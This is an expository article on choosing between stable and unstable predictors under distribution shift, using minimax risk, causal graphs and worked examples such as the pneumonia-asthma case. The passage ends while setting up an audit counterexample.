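# Minimax Risk and Relative Performance: Choosing Between Stable and Unstable Predictors Under Distribution Shift

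## Stable and unstable predictors

A predictor is a rule that estimates an unknown outcome from the known features of a case, such as a patient's age or a test result. Developers fit the rule to data from one place and period and then use it elsewhere, where the features and the outcome may be related differently. Researchers call this difference distribution shift, or dataset shift. A *stable* predictor relies only on relations that stay the same in every setting under consideration. An *unstable* predictor also uses relations that improve its accuracy on the training data but may change after deployment. Which is better depends on the scoring criterion. Stable predictors tend to perform better in the worst case, while unstable predictors are often more accurate when settings differ only moderately.

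### The pneumonia case

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou et al., 2015) revisits a mid-1990s project that has become a stock example. The project aimed to predict each pneumonia patient's probability of death, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. One of the methods tested produced readable if-then rules, including the rule that a history of asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of dying.

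Doctors consider asthma a serious risk factor in pneumonia, so the rule looked absurd, but it matched the data. Hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients directly to intensive care, where aggressive treatment brought their death rate below that of pneumonia patients in general. A later account, AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, adds the doctors' guess that people with asthma pay more attention to their breathing and so reach care sooner. The rule described hospital patients correctly, but it was dangerous to use for deciding whom to send home, because asthmatics who stay out of hospital run a much higher risk.

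The most accurate models in the project were neural networks. On one dataset they reached an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method. (AUC is the chance that a model ranks a patient who died above one who survived.) But the team judged the networks too risky to use on real patients. They reasoned that since the rule learner had picked up the asthma pattern, the networks surely had too, and nobody could inspect the networks for similar patterns. Logistic regression had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but the team could change its weight on asthma.

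Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues fitted a newer, more readable type of model to data on 14,199 pneumonia patients from that work, 10.86% of whom had died. Asthma again appeared protective, and the researchers suspected a similar problem with chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. Testing on held-out patients from the same dataset does not expose such a problem, because the same admission practices applied to them. If anything, the asthma rule improves the model's score.

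### Environments, risk and causal graphs

Subbaswamy, Chen and Saria (2019), in *The Hierarchy of Stable Distributions and Operators*, describe the case as a change of environment. An *environment* is one setting, such as a hospital or a season, with its own joint distribution of features and outcome. A predictor's *risk* in an environment is its expected loss there; with squared error as the loss, this is the average of (outcome − prediction)². The *shift set* is the set of environments considered in a comparison. Someone has to choose this set, and the choice matters a great deal. For pneumonia, it might contain every conceivable policy on intensive care, or only the policies that hospitals actually follow. A predictor's *worst-case risk* is its largest risk in the shift set. The *minimax predictor* is the allowed predictor with the smallest worst-case risk, and that risk is the *minimax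 risk*.

To say which relations can change, Subbaswamy and colleagues use a structural causal model. This is a list of equations, one for each variable, in which the variable's direct causes and a noise term U determine its value:

V = f(direct causes of V, U)

Each equation is a mechanism. Drawing an arrow, or edge, from every direct cause to its effect produces a causal graph. All environments in the shift set share this graph, but some of their mechanisms differ. A mechanism may change in any way, only in its average level, or only in the strength of a single edge. An edge is unstable if its strength or the whole mechanism behind it can change. In the pneumonia graph, the unstable edge runs from asthma to intensive care, because admission policy determines its strength.

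A distribution of the outcome given some features is stable if it is the same in every environment of the shift set, and a stable predictor is a model of such a distribution. The simplest candidate is the distribution of the outcome given all its direct causes. The outcome can be written as Y = f(X, U), where X stands for the direct causes and the noise U is independent of X. When X = x, Y equals f(x, U), so its distribution depends only on f and the noise. Changing the equations of other variables, including those that generate X, can therefore change how often each value x occurs, but not the distribution of Y given x.

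The same argument works with probabilities. The joint distribution is a product that has one factor for each variable given its direct causes, and a change in one mechanism replaces one factor and leaves the others alone. Now suppose that a predictor also uses an effect of the outcome. By Bayes' rule,

p(outcome | causes, effect) is proportional to p(outcome | causes) × p(effect | outcome)

The second factor on the right is the mechanism of the effect. If that mechanism shifts, so does the prediction one should make. *Stabilizing Variable Selection and Regression* (Pfister, Williams and colleagues, 2021) states the point in terms of interventions, which replace single equations. It states that an intervention that does not directly target the outcome never affects the relation between the outcome and its direct causes, but can change the outcome's relation to other variables.

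The argument holds only if the mechanism that produces the outcome does not change. If a disease becomes more common for reasons that no feature captures, even conditioning on its direct causes does not give a stable distribution. The argument also requires data on the right variables. In the pneumonia case, the records did not show whether patients received intensive care. Subbaswamy and colleagues observe that if they had, the distribution of death given pneumonia, asthma and intensive care would have been stable under changes in admission policy. Asthma would then no longer have been a proxy for the treatment that usually came with it.

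### Hidden common causes

An unobserved common cause, or confounder, undermines the argument at the point where the noise has to be independent of the direct causes. A small calculation makes this concrete. Let a hidden variable H affect both a feature X and the outcome Y:

X = aH + E  
Y = X + H + noise

with H and E independent and of variance 1, and the noise independent of both. Someone who sees only X uses it partly as a clue to H, and how good a clue it is depends on a. The best linear prediction of Y is X multiplied by 1 + a/(a² + 1). That multiplier is 1.5 when a = 1, 1 when a = 0 and 0.5 when a = −1. The equation for Y is identical in all three cases, and X is a direct cause of Y throughout, yet the relation between X and Y that an analyst can observe has moved.

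In a realistic version, a developer wants to diagnose pneumonia from a chest X-ray and its stylistic features, such as orientation and colouring. The hospital department a patient visits is related to the chance of pneumonia, and also to the image's style, because departments have their own equipment and protocols. The dataset does not record the department. Subbaswamy, Chen and Saria (2022), in *A Unifying Causal Framework for Analyzing Dataset Shift-Stable Learning Algorithms*, a rewrite of the 2019 paper, explain that a model of pneumonia given image and style will then learn the association between style and pneumonia that arises through the department, and will be unstable when style preferences change. If the dataset recorded the department, a model that also conditioned on it would be stable.

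Both verdicts follow from a general test. A distribution of the outcome given some features is stable if the outcome's mechanism is stable and no active path from those features to the outcome contains an unstable edge. A path is active if it carries statistical association after conditioning on the chosen features.

Leaving out features can make a predictor stable, but it works poorly in the X-ray case. Image and style both connect to pneumonia through the department, so the only stable ordinary conditional distribution is the one with no features, which is the overall frequency of pneumonia. A better stable predictor models pneumonia given the image in a hypothetical world where someone sets the style from outside, regardless of the department, which removes the unstable edge. *Preventing Failures Due to Dataset Shift* (Subbaswamy, Schulam and Saria, 2019) develops an estimator of this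 type, which removes the unstable mechanism from the product of factors that makes up the joint distribution. Some stable predictors therefore waste far more information than others.

### A linear example

A model with three variables is enough to compare the two kinds of predictor in numbers. Let C be a measured cause of an illness, Y the severity of the illness, and S a test result that depends on local practice:

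C is standard normal  
Y = C + N  
S = kY + M

N and M are normal with mean 0 and variance 1, independent of each other and of C. N stands for everything else that makes the illness better or worse, and M is noise in the test. The strength k varies by environment and equals 1 in training. The edge from C to Y is stable, and the edge from Y to S is unstable.

Features like S are common in medical records. Subbaswamy and colleagues cite a model of three-year mortality in which the time of the order was more predictive than the result for 68% of laboratory tests. Hospital policy and physicians' preferences determine that timing, and both vary from place to place.

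The stable predictor uses only the cause, C. Given C, the outcome Y has mean C in every environment, so the predictor predicts C. Its error is Y − C = N, and its risk is the variance of N, which is 1 for every k.

The unstable predictor is the best combination of C and S in the training environment. Try the prediction aC + bS with k = 1. Its error is

Y − aC − bS = (1 − a − b)C + (1 − b)N − bM

Since C, N and M are independent with variance 1, the risk is (1 − a − b)² + (1 − b)² + b². Setting a = 1 − b removes the first term, and b = ½ minimizes the other two. The unstable predictor is therefore (C + S)/2, with a training risk of 0.5, half that of the stable predictor. Because all the variables are normal, no nonlinear rule would do better. The weights are equal because, in training, C and S each differ from Y by an independent error of variance 1.

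Now keep these weights and let k change. The error becomes

Y − (C + S)/2 = ½(1 − k)C + ½(2 − k)N − ½M

and its variance, the risk, is

¼[(1 − k)² + (2 − k)² + 1] = k²/2 − 3k/2 + 3/2

| Strength k | Risk of the stable predictor, C | Risk of the unstable predictor, (C + S)/2 |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1 | 3.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 1 (training) | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 1 | 1.5 |

At k = 0, the null environment, the test carries no information about the illness. The unstable predictor does worse there than the stable one because it still gives half its weight to S, which is now pure noise, and only half to C. At k = −1 the test is misleading because it reads low in the sickest patients. At k = 2 the unstable predictor has the same risk as in training. The stronger link lets S account for more of N, the part of the illness that C misses, and this gain exactly offsets the loss from weights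 that no longer fit. The unstable predictor has its lowest risk, 0.375, at k = 1.5, so a shift away from training can also help it.

The training data alone would not have revealed the problem with S, since the best fit gives the two features equal weight. Detecting it requires knowledge of how the data arise or data from several environments. Pfister and colleagues give an example of the second kind with almost the same equations, but the environment adds a constant to the test result instead of altering its strength. If v is the variance of that constant across the training environments, ordinary least squares on the pooled data gives the cause a weight of (1 + v)/(2 + v) and the test a weight of 1/(2 + v). With v = 0 both weights are one half, as above. With v = 8 they are 0.9 and 0.1, and as v grows without limit the regression approaches the stable predictor. Varied training data can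 therefore partly substitute for a causal graph, but only for the kinds of variation the data contain.

### Worst case against average

According to Subbaswamy and colleagues, many earlier works had demonstrated or proved that an unstable model has worse minimax risk than a stable one when shifts can be arbitrarily strong. In the example, the unstable predictor's risk includes a k²/2 term and has no upper bound, while the stable predictor's risk is always 1. The 2019 paper contrasts this with average performance over the environments a user expects to meet. By that measure, discarding a relation that can change may reduce accuracy, especially when environments vary little.

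The 2019 text studies this trade-off in linear models, using regret (a predictor's risk minus that of the best predictor for the same environment) and prior probabilities for the possible shifts. The 2022 journal text considers bounded losses instead and identifies a minimax-optimal predictor that a developer would train in a hypothetical worst-case environment. It also reports tests of these ideas on hospital data about sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection.

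In the illness example, the stable predictor's risk is 0.5 higher than the unstable predictor's if the next hospital resembles the training hospital, and 2.5 lower if the next hospital has k = −1. Which predictor is better depends on which values of k belong in the shift set and on whether anyone can say how likely they are.

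## Why unbounded shifts favour the stable predictor

Even when the probabilities of the various strengths k are unknown, a developer can apply the minimax criterion, which compares predictors only by their risk in their worst environments. If the risk R(g, e) of a predictor g has no upper limit over the environments e in the shift set, its worst-case risk is infinite. The result also depends on which predictors are included in the comparison, because the best linear rule can still lose to a nonlinear one.

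The statistician Abraham Wald built a general theory of statistical decisions around this criterion in the 1940s. He treated the choice of a rule as a game against an opponent who picks the state of the world that maximizes the loss. Usually no such opponent exists, but some situations come close. *Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets* (Kühne, Schur and Peters, 2026) describes an insurer whose pricing formula uses a car's colour and its number of safety features. Customers can query the formula online and then change either one to lower their premium. Installing safety features changes the chance of a claim, whereas choosing another colour changes only the prediction. The customers are trying to save money, not to maximize the insurer's error. Whatever their aim, that error cannot exceed the worst-case risk over the changes they can make.

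The claim that stable predictors win in the worst case can mean two things. It may mean that the stable predictor has a lower worst-case risk than the unstable predictor a developer has fitted, such as (C + S)/2 in the illness example. Or it may mean that no predictor has a lower worst-case risk than the stable one. (C + S)/2 is a weak comparison because it is the best rule for the training hospital and was not designed for others. A more careful developer could give the test a smaller weight or cap its influence, and under the second meaning the stable predictor must do at least as well as that rule in the worst case too.

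### Against one fitted predictor

The argument's premises are that the stable predictor's risk is the same in every environment and that the unstable predictor's risk grows without limit as the shift grows. If both hold, a large enough shift makes the unstable predictor worse than the stable one.

In their 2019 paper, Subbaswamy and colleagues prove the premise about the stable predictor for linear models in which all variables are normal with mean 0. With unlimited training data, the stable predictor equals the mean of the outcome given the features it uses, so its risk is the variance of the outcome around that mean, averaged over all cases. The outcome's distribution given those features is stable, so its variance at any particular feature values is the same in every environment. Only the frequency of each combination of feature values can change, and this does not affect the risk because,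 with normal variables, the variance around the mean is equal at all feature values.

Without that last property, the risk of a stable predictor can change between environments. Suppose that in every hospital severity has variance 1 around its predicted value among younger patients and variance 4 among older ones. The stable predictor's risk is then 1.6 in a hospital where a fifth of the patients are older and 2.8 in one where three fifths are. The relation between features and outcome is the same in both hospitals, but the second has more older patients, whose severity is harder to predict. The result does not require normality, though. Kühne and colleagues point out that if the outcome is any function of its direct causes plus independent noise with mean 0, a predictor based on those causes has a risk equal to the variance of the noise in every environment. The illness example fits this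 description, with Y = C + N and a risk of 1.

The theorem also covers stable predictors that correct a feature instead of dropping it. In an example from Subbaswamy and colleagues, the outcome affects a feature X, the strength of that effect is unstable, and X affects another feature, Z. Subtracting X's contribution from Z leaves a quantity that a stable predictor can use, and that predictor's risk is also constant.

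For the unstable predictor, take any linear rule aC + bS. Its error is (1 − a − bk)C + (1 − bk)N − bM, so its risk is

(1 − a − bk)² + (1 − bk)² + b²

Multiplying out gives a term 2b²k², which dominates when |k| is large. With a = b = ½, this is the k²/2 of the previous section. Giving the test a smaller weight slows the growth in risk, but the risk still increases without limit. For example, the rule 0.99C + 0.01S has a risk of about 181 at k = 1,000. Among linear rules, therefore, only those with b = 0 have a finite worst-case risk when k can take any value.

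Subbaswamy and colleagues support this premise with a plotted example, not a theorem. In their plot the unstable predictor does better than the stable one over an interval around the training environment, and outside it the error rises steeply. How general is the pattern? The unlimited growth in the illness example has two sources: a predictor that responds to S in proportion to its size, and a loss that has no ceiling. With a bounded loss, no predictor's risk can grow forever. The same is true if the predictor limits how far S can move it. Consider a capped rule that ignores the size of the test result and uses only its sign, predicting C + 0.46 when S is positive and C − 0.46 when S is negative. Its risk is

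1 + 0.46² − 2 × 0.46 × √(2/π) × k/√(2k² + 1)

where the last term comes from the average product of N and the sign of S.

| Strength k | Stable predictor, C | Fitted predictor, (C + S)/2 | Capped rule, C ± 0.46 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | 1 | 66.5 | 1.73 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.21 |
| 1 (training) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.79 |
| 10 | 1 | 36.5 | 0.69 |

The capped rule beats the stable predictor in training, and its risk stays below 1.74 however strong the shift. It still has a higher worst-case risk than C when k can be any number. Because its risk is bounded, ruling out every such predictor takes an argument that doesn't depend on errors growing without limit.

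### Against every predictor

Suppose the stable predictor has the same risk, r, throughout the shift set. Suppose also that the set contains one environment, e₀, in which no predictor has a risk below r. Then for any rival g,

worst-case risk of g ≥ R(g, e₀) ≥ r = worst-case risk of the stable predictor

The inequality on the left holds because a maximum is at least as large as any of its members. The next one holds because no predictor has lower risk than r in e₀. So no predictor, linear or not, has a lower worst-case risk than the stable one. The proof does not depend on the size of the shifts.

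The natural candidate for e₀ is the null environment, where the coefficients of all unstable edges are zero. Subbaswamy and colleagues prove, again for linear normal models, that the best predictor using every feature has the same risk there as the optimal stable predictor. Setting a coefficient to zero amounts to deleting the edge, and the optimal stable predictor removes only the unstable edges, so in the null environment it already uses all the available information. The result need not hold for other stable predictors. In the chest X-ray example, a model that ignores all features and predicts the overall frequency of pneumonia is also stable, but a better predictor can beat it even where the unstable edge is absent.

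In the illness example, S is pure noise at k = 0, and the risk of any predictor g there is

R(g, k = 0) = 1 + average of (g − C)²

This is 1 for the stable predictor and more than 1 for any other predictor. (For the capped rule it is 1 + 0.46², the 1.21 in the table.) So whenever the shift set contains k = 0, the minimax risk is 1 and only C attains it.

C can therefore be the minimax predictor without large shifts. A shift set containing only the training hospital (k = 1) and a hospital at k = 0 is enough. Researchers usually state the result for arbitrarily strong shifts, and C is also minimax over a set that allows every strength, but partly because that set includes k = 0. Extreme environments greatly increase the risk of (C + S)/2, but the null environment (k = 0) determines the minimax risk. If the set contains only k = 1 and k = 2, (C + S)/2 has a risk of 0.5 in both environments,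 so C, with a risk of 1, is far from minimax.

A null environment is often easy to imagine. As the previous section mentioned, the time of a laboratory order can predict mortality because doctors order some tests in a hurry when a patient looks ill. If a hospital decides to draw everyone's blood at six in the morning, the time no longer indicates which patients looked ill. The argument requires only that the signal might vanish, not that hurried orders might signal good health in some other hospital.

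### When the other features may do anything

Rojas-Carulla, Schölkopf and colleagues (2015) prove a theorem of this kind in *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning* without starting from a causal graph. They assume data from several training environments and that the distribution of the outcome given some subset of the features, the invariant set, is the same in all of these environments. They also assume that the outcome is a linear function of those features plus independent noise, with the same noise distribution everywhere. Their predictor regresses the outcome on the invariant set and gives every other feature a weight of zero.

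The theorem assumes the developer knows only that the distribution of the outcome given the invariant features will be the same in the future environment. Apart from a technical condition on densities, the environment is otherwise unrestricted. The other features can have any relation to the outcome, and the distribution of the invariant features can change. Across all distributions that meet these conditions, the regression on the invariant features has the smallest worst-case risk.

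One can see why by taking any distribution in the set and building a null environment from it, which keeps the invariant features and the outcome as they are but redraws the other features independently of both. This environment is also in the set. The redrawn features are useless there, so the stable predictor is optimal, and its risk is the same as before the redrawing. Any rival therefore does at least as badly in the null environment as the stable predictor did in the original one. Since the original was arbitrary, the rival's worst-case risk cannot be lower than the stable predictor's. This argument does not need constant risk, so it also works for the hospitals with different shares of older patients, provided the stable predictor is the true conditional mean. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues give both linear and nonlinear versions of the theorem.

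How much this should reassure a developer depends mostly on the assumption that the invariance extends to the future environment, which the training data cannot test. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues acknowledge this, and believe nobody can say anything nontrivial about unseen environments without an assumption of this kind.

Their method for finding the invariant set can also fail when the training environments vary too little. It fits a regression for each subset of the features and tests whether the errors have the same distribution in all training environments. Among the subsets that pass, it selects the one with the lowest error on held-out data. If the data in the illness example come from several hospitals that all have k = 1, the pair C and S passes the test, because nothing varies between hospitals, and it has half the error of C alone. The method then selects (C + S)/2. The theorem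 still applies, but it guarantees a minimax predictor only over environments in which the outcome keeps its training relation to C and S together, so it gives no protection at hospitals where k has changed.

Kühne and colleagues observe that the set of distributions in the theorem depends on the invariant set one starts from. If the illness example includes a second test, T = Y + noise of variance 1, which every hospital performs in the same way, then C alone and C with T are both invariant sets. By the theorem, C is minimax with a risk of 1 over environments where T may also change, and (C + T)/2 is minimax with a risk of 0.5 over environments where the outcome's relation to C and T stays fixed. Neither result helps to choose between the two predictors. *Which Invariance Should We Transfer?* (2021) addresses that choice by comparing the worst-case risk of stable predictors.

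### Hidden causes

The results so far assume that some set of recorded features has a stable relation to the outcome. With a hidden common cause there may be no useful set of this kind. Christiansen, Pfister and colleagues (2021), in *A causal framework for distribution generalization*, show that the constant-risk argument still goes through if one replaces the observed relation with the causal one. In their model

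Y = f(X) + ξ

where f, the causal function, gives the effect of the features on the outcome, and ξ collects noise and hidden causes and has mean 0. The hidden causes may also affect X, so X and ξ can be correlated. A shift changes the equation for X but leaves the equation for Y alone. The risk of any predictor g is then the sum of

- the average of (f(X) − g(X))², which is the cost of departing from the causal function,
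- the average of ξ², which no shift in X can alter, and
- twice the average of ξ × (f(X) − g(X)), which can be negative if g uses X as a clue to the hidden causes.

The causal function's risk consists of only the middle term, so it is constant. Another predictor can do better only through the last term. Christiansen and colleagues call a shift *confounding-removing* if it makes X independent of the hidden causes, as random assignment of X would. Under such a shift the last term is zero, so no predictor can have lower risk than the causal function. One confounding-removing shift in the shift set is enough to make the causal function minimax, however many other shifts the set contains. Their proof is the argument with e₀ from above, and it does not require f to be linear.

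The earlier example of a hidden cause, with X = aH + E and Y = X + H + noise, illustrates this pattern. The risks given here exclude the variance of the noise in Y, which adds the same amount to each. The causal function, X, has a risk of 1 for every a. The best predictor in training, where a = 1, is 1.5X, with a risk of 0.5. Its risk rises to 1.25 at a = 0, which is the confounding-removing case, and to 2.5 at a = −1.

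The illness example fits the same framework. Christiansen and colleagues show how to recast a model in which a feature is an effect of the outcome. Here, the recast model treats N, the part of the illness that C does not explain, as the hidden cause. The test S then depends on C and N, and setting k = 0 removes the dependence on N.

In the illness example, regressing Y on C recovers the stable predictor from training data alone. With a true hidden cause, regression can fail to recover it. When a = 1, regressing Y on X gives 1.5X instead of the causal function, however much data we have from that environment. One remedy is an instrument, a recorded variable that affects X, is unrelated to the hidden cause, and affects the outcome only through X. *Exploiting Independent Instruments* (2022) considers predictors whose errors are independent of the instrument. Their expected loss stays the same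 when the instrument's distribution changes, as long as the instrument takes only values seen in training. If the class of shifts is rich enough, the best predictor of this type is also worst-case optimal.

### Unbounded variation in all directions

What if the shift set contains no confounding-removing shift, so that every environment offers some clue to the hidden causes? Christiansen and colleagues first limit how far a successful rival can stray. Let V be the average of ξ² and D the average of (f(X) − g(X))² in some environment. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the last of the three terms in the risk is never below −2√(DV), so the rival's risk is at least

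D + V − 2√(DV)

If g does at least as well as the causal function in the worst case, this cannot exceed V. Hence D ≤ 2√(DV), so D ≤ 4V. A minimax predictor must satisfy this bound in every environment of the shift set, so its typical distance from the causal function is at most twice the standard deviation of ξ. The bound limits the distance between predictions, but the two risks need not be close. If X determines ξ completely, the minimax risk can be zero while the causal function's risk is V.

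Suppose the causal function f and a rival predictor g are both linear but give the features different weights. The difference f(X) − g(X) is then a weighted sum of the features. If the average square of that sum exceeds 4V in some environment, g must have a higher worst-case risk than f. Ruling out every linear rival this way requires environments that make the average square of every weighted sum as large as one likes. Christiansen and colleagues require that the smallest eigenvalue of the matrix of average products of the features have no upper limit over the shift set. That eigenvalue is the smallest average square of any weighted sum whose squared weights add up to 1. Under this condition, the causal function is the only minimax predictor among linear ones. The condition holds, for instance, if a shift can add independent random amounts of any variance to all features at once.

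Shifts can be unbounded in each feature without being unbounded in all directions. Suppose a hospital's blood analyser drifts by an unknown amount D of any size. It measures each patient's sample, S₁ = Y + M + D, and a reference sample, S₂ = D. Both readings can be off by any amount, but their difference is always Y + M, so the drift cannot raise the risk of a predictor that uses the readings only through their difference. One such predictor, (C + S₁ − S₂)/2, has a risk of 0.5 whatever the drift, while C alone has a risk of 1 and is therefore not minimax.

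The illness example also fails the condition, because C has variance 1 in every hospital and so the smallest eigenvalue never rises above 1. It falls from 1 towards ½ as k grows. The conclusion still holds there for linear rules, since any weight on S makes the risk unbounded and C is the best rule without S. The condition is therefore sufficient but not necessary.

This result depends on the restriction to linear predictors. If k can take any value from 1 upwards, shifts are unlimited but the test always points in the right direction. Among linear rules, C is still minimax, by the same reasoning as before. But the capped rule C ± 0.46 beats it in every environment of this shift set. The capped rule's risk is highest at k = 1, where it is 0.79, and falls as k grows. Unlimited shifts alone therefore do not make the stable predictor minimax among all rules. Here, the shift set would also have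 to include k = 0, or some other environment in which no rule does better than C.

A predictor tailored to the shift set can fail if the developer draws the set too narrowly, as Christiansen and colleagues show. Their example has one feature that is positively correlated with ξ, and the developer expects shifts that raise it by up to K. The linear minimax predictor for these shifts differs from the causal function and has a lower worst-case risk. But if the feature rises by more than K, the tailored predictor's risk can become arbitrarily large, while the causal function's risk stays the same. A developer who relies on a null environment does not have this problem, because once the shift set contains one, adding environments changes neither the minimax predictor nor the minimax risk, provided the stable predictor's risk in them is no higher.

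## When the stable predictor is not the minimax choice

The argument for the stable predictor assumes that there is an environment e₀ in which no rule beats it, and that its risk is no higher in any other environment than in e₀. The linear normal models of the previous section meet both conditions, but many realistic problems do not. In some of those problems, a predictor that uses a relation that can change between environments has lower worst-case risk than the stable predictor.

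### Changes in the outcome itself

Every result so far held the outcome's mechanism fixed. Suppose instead that a new strain makes every patient in the illness example sicker by an unknown amount d, while the test keeps its training strength:

Y = C + d + N  
S = Y + M

The cause C was the safe feature when testing practice could change, but it is dangerous here. C doesn't reflect the new strain, so using C as the prediction has a risk of 1 + d². The test result S does rise with d. Predicting with (C + S)/2 gives an error of ½(d + N − M) and a risk of ½ + d²/4, which at d = 2 is 1.5, compared with 5 for C. Using S alone gives an error of −M and a risk of 1 for every d. If d can be any number, S is the minimax predictor among linear rules, because any weight on the test other than 1 leaves a multiple of d in the error.

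No distribution of the outcome given these features is stable. The best rule for a known d is (C + S + d)/2, which changes with d. *The Causal Structure of Domain Invariant Supervised Representation Learning* (Wang and Veitch, 2022) describes the same difficulty for a broad class of problems in which the outcome produces the features. In the paper's example, a model screens retinal photographs at 11 clinics in Thailand for diabetic retinopathy, which damages the eye's blood vessels. Lighting, worn cameras and inconsistent use of eye drops alter the photographs, and a developer can try to train only on aspects of the image that these factors do not affect. Even then, no single rule is optimal at every clinic if the disease is more common at some than at others.

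The damage is limited, though, because the risk at a new clinic is the training loss with each case reweighted by how much more or less common its outcome has become. Suppose the average loss is 0.04 for healthy patients and 0.30 for patients with the disease. The risk is then 0.066 where 10% of patients have the disease and 0.144 where 40% do, and it cannot exceed 0.30. Wang and Veitch think that small shifts of this kind are common, so they expect invariant features to help often. They can give no guarantee when a hidden factor changes how the outcome depends on the features. For instance, whether readers call a product review helpful may depend on how upbeat they are as well as on the text, and book buyers may be more or less upbeat than electronics buyers.

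### Shifts in the stable features

A stable predictor can do worse after deployment even when the outcome's mechanism stays the same, because it meets harder cases. *GRIT* (Bai, Currie and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) separates this effect from the harm caused by relations that can change. GRIT is a training method that uses pairs of inputs with the same relevant content, such as one bird against two backgrounds, to find and remove unstable directions in the features. Its theory concerns yes/no outcomes and predictors that turn a weighted sum of the features, called the score, into a probability. The loss is the log loss, minus the logarithm of the probability that the predictor gave to the outcome that occurred.

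The proof places a hypothetical *bridge* environment between training and deployment. In the bridge, the stable features and the outcome behave as in training, while the unstable features already behave as they will after deployment. Moving from training to the bridge therefore changes only the unstable relations. Moving from the bridge to deployment changes only how common each combination of stable features is. Bai and colleagues show that

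deployment risk ≤ training risk + bridge term + average change in the score

The bridge term is the difference in risk between the bridge and deployment. The last term is the average absolute difference in scores between training cases and bridge cases matched on stable features and outcome. A stable predictor ignores the unstable features, so its last term is zero, but its bridge term can still be large.

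We can calculate the same two steps exactly in the illness example. If k falls from 1 to −1 and the variance of C rises from 1 to 4, the risk of (C + S)/2 rises from 0.5 in training to 3.5 in the bridge and 6.5 after deployment, while the risk of C stays at 1. In the earlier example with older patients, whose severity is harder to predict, the stable predictor's risk stays at 1.6 from training to the bridge and then rises to 2.8.

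With yes/no outcomes, constant risk is the exception. If the stable features give a patient a probability θ of having a disease, the lowest possible expected log loss for that patient is

−θ log θ − (1 − θ) log(1 − θ)

The minimum risk for a patient is 0.69 when θ = 0.5 and 0.33 when θ is 0.1 or 0.9. A hospital where a fifth of patients have θ = 0.5 and the rest have θ = 0.9 therefore has a minimum risk of 0.40. If three fifths have θ = 0.5, the minimum is 0.55. Bai and colleagues prove that the same rule can be the best in both hospitals, among rules that use only stable features, and still have a different risk in each.

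Varying risk alone does not stop the stable predictor from being minimax, because the redrawing argument of the previous section works without equal risks. However, that argument needs a way to turn the unstable features into noise without changing anything else the stable predictor uses.

### A ceiling on the loss

The argument against a particular fitted predictor also assumed that its risk grows without limit. Bai and colleagues prove a version of this for the log loss. If a score gives any weight to an unstable direction, there are environments with the same stable features and outcomes as in training in which the predictor misclassifies nearly every case and its risk tends to infinity. In these environments, the unstable features shift further and further in the direction that makes the predictor wrong.

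The Brier score, another common loss for yes/no outcomes, is (y − p)², where y is 0 or 1 and p is the predicted probability, so it never exceeds 1. In the environments just described it would approach 1, so the unstable predictor still does badly there even though the loss is bounded. But the worst-case losses being compared are now finite. If the features can take only a few values, an unstable predictor's worst case may be quite mild, and may even be better than a stable predictor's.

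### Three levels of stable predictor

There can also be more than one stable predictor. Subbaswamy and colleagues sort stable distributions into three levels by how precisely each removes unstable edges from the causal graph.

To see the difference, add to the original illness example (Y = C + N, with the strength k varying) a triage score that sums the test result and a doctor's own noisy impression of the patient:

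T = S + Y + L

L is independent noise with variance 1, and doctors form the score in the same way everywhere.

A level 1 distribution is an ordinary conditional distribution of the outcome given some of the recorded features. S and T both depend on k, so the only useful choice is to condition on C alone, which has a risk of 1. This throws away the doctor's impression, although nothing about the impression is unstable. But a developer can always fit a level 1 distribution directly to training data.

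At level 2, as in the chest X-ray example, the developer models a world in which someone sets S from outside, written do(S). This deletes every arrow into S. In that world, T − S = Y + L is a second reading of the illness, and the best prediction is (C + T − S)/2. Its error is (N − L)/2, so its risk is 0.5 for every k. But the intervention also deletes stable arrows into S. If an undiagnosed infection both worsens the illness and raises the test reading, do(S) removes a link that could help the prediction. Hidden causes can also make it impossible to work out the interventional distribution from training data.

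Level 3 distributions are counterfactual and can remove a single arrow. The developer asks what the test result would have been if the illness had not influenced it, with everything else unchanged. This removes the arrow from Y to S and keeps the one from the infection. Computing such a distribution usually requires assumptions about the form of the equations, such as linearity, and the developer cannot always check the answer by experiment.

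Each level contains the one below, since one can rewrite any level 1 distribution as a level 2 distribution and any level 2 distribution as a level 3 distribution. The best predictor at a higher level is therefore never worse than the best at a lower level, although a particular higher-level predictor can be worse than a lower-level one.

### A game against nature

Subbaswamy and colleagues frame the search for the predictor with the lowest worst-case risk as a game. Only the mechanism of one feature, W, can change, and it can change in any way. A modeller picks an environment and uses the rule that is optimal there. An opponent, nature, then picks the environment in which that rule has the highest risk. For classification with a bounded loss, an existing theorem of game theory implies that the modeller should pick the *least favourable environment*, the one in which the lowest achievable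 risk is highest.

A short argument shows why, at least for smooth losses such as the Brier score. Let Q\* be this environment, V its lowest achievable risk, and h\* its optimal rule. By the previous section's argument, with Q\* as e₀, no rule can have a worst-case risk below V. Now suppose h\* had a risk above V in some other environment Q. A mixture of the two, in which a small fraction t of cases followed Q's mechanism for W, would also be an allowed environment. The cases from Q would raise the risk of h\* by an amount proportional to t, while adjusting h\* to the mixture would reduce the risk only by an amount proportional to t². For small enough t, the lowest achievable risk in the mixture would then exceed V, which contradicts the choice of Q\*. So the risk of h\* is at most V in every environment, and h\* is minimax.

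In the illness example without the triage score, the lowest achievable risk at strength k is 1/(1 + k²), which is highest in the null environment, k = 0, where the optimal rule is C. If the shift set contains only k = 1 and k = 2, the lowest achievable risks are 0.5 and 0.2. The training hospital (k = 1) is then the least favourable environment, and (C + S)/2 is minimax because its risk is 0.5 in both environments.

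An interventional predictor is optimal in a null environment, where W is uniformly distributed regardless of its causes. Subbaswamy and colleagues prove that modelling the outcome under do(W) is equivalent to fitting an ordinary model in this environment. Intervening removes the factor for W's mechanism from the joint distribution, while the uniform distribution makes that factor a constant, which does not affect the prediction. If the null environment is not the least favourable one, the interventional predictor need not be minimax.

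### An audit example

Their counterexample has three yes/no variables, which can be read as a medical example. Half of all patients have an infection (Y = 1). A doctor either prescribes an antibiotic (W = 1) or does not. Auditors flag (Z = 1) every file in which that decision was wrong and a random half of the files in which it was right. A researcher estimates the probability of infection from the prescription decision and the flag. Let α be the share of patients whose doctors decide correctly, which can vary from 0 to 1 across hospitals.

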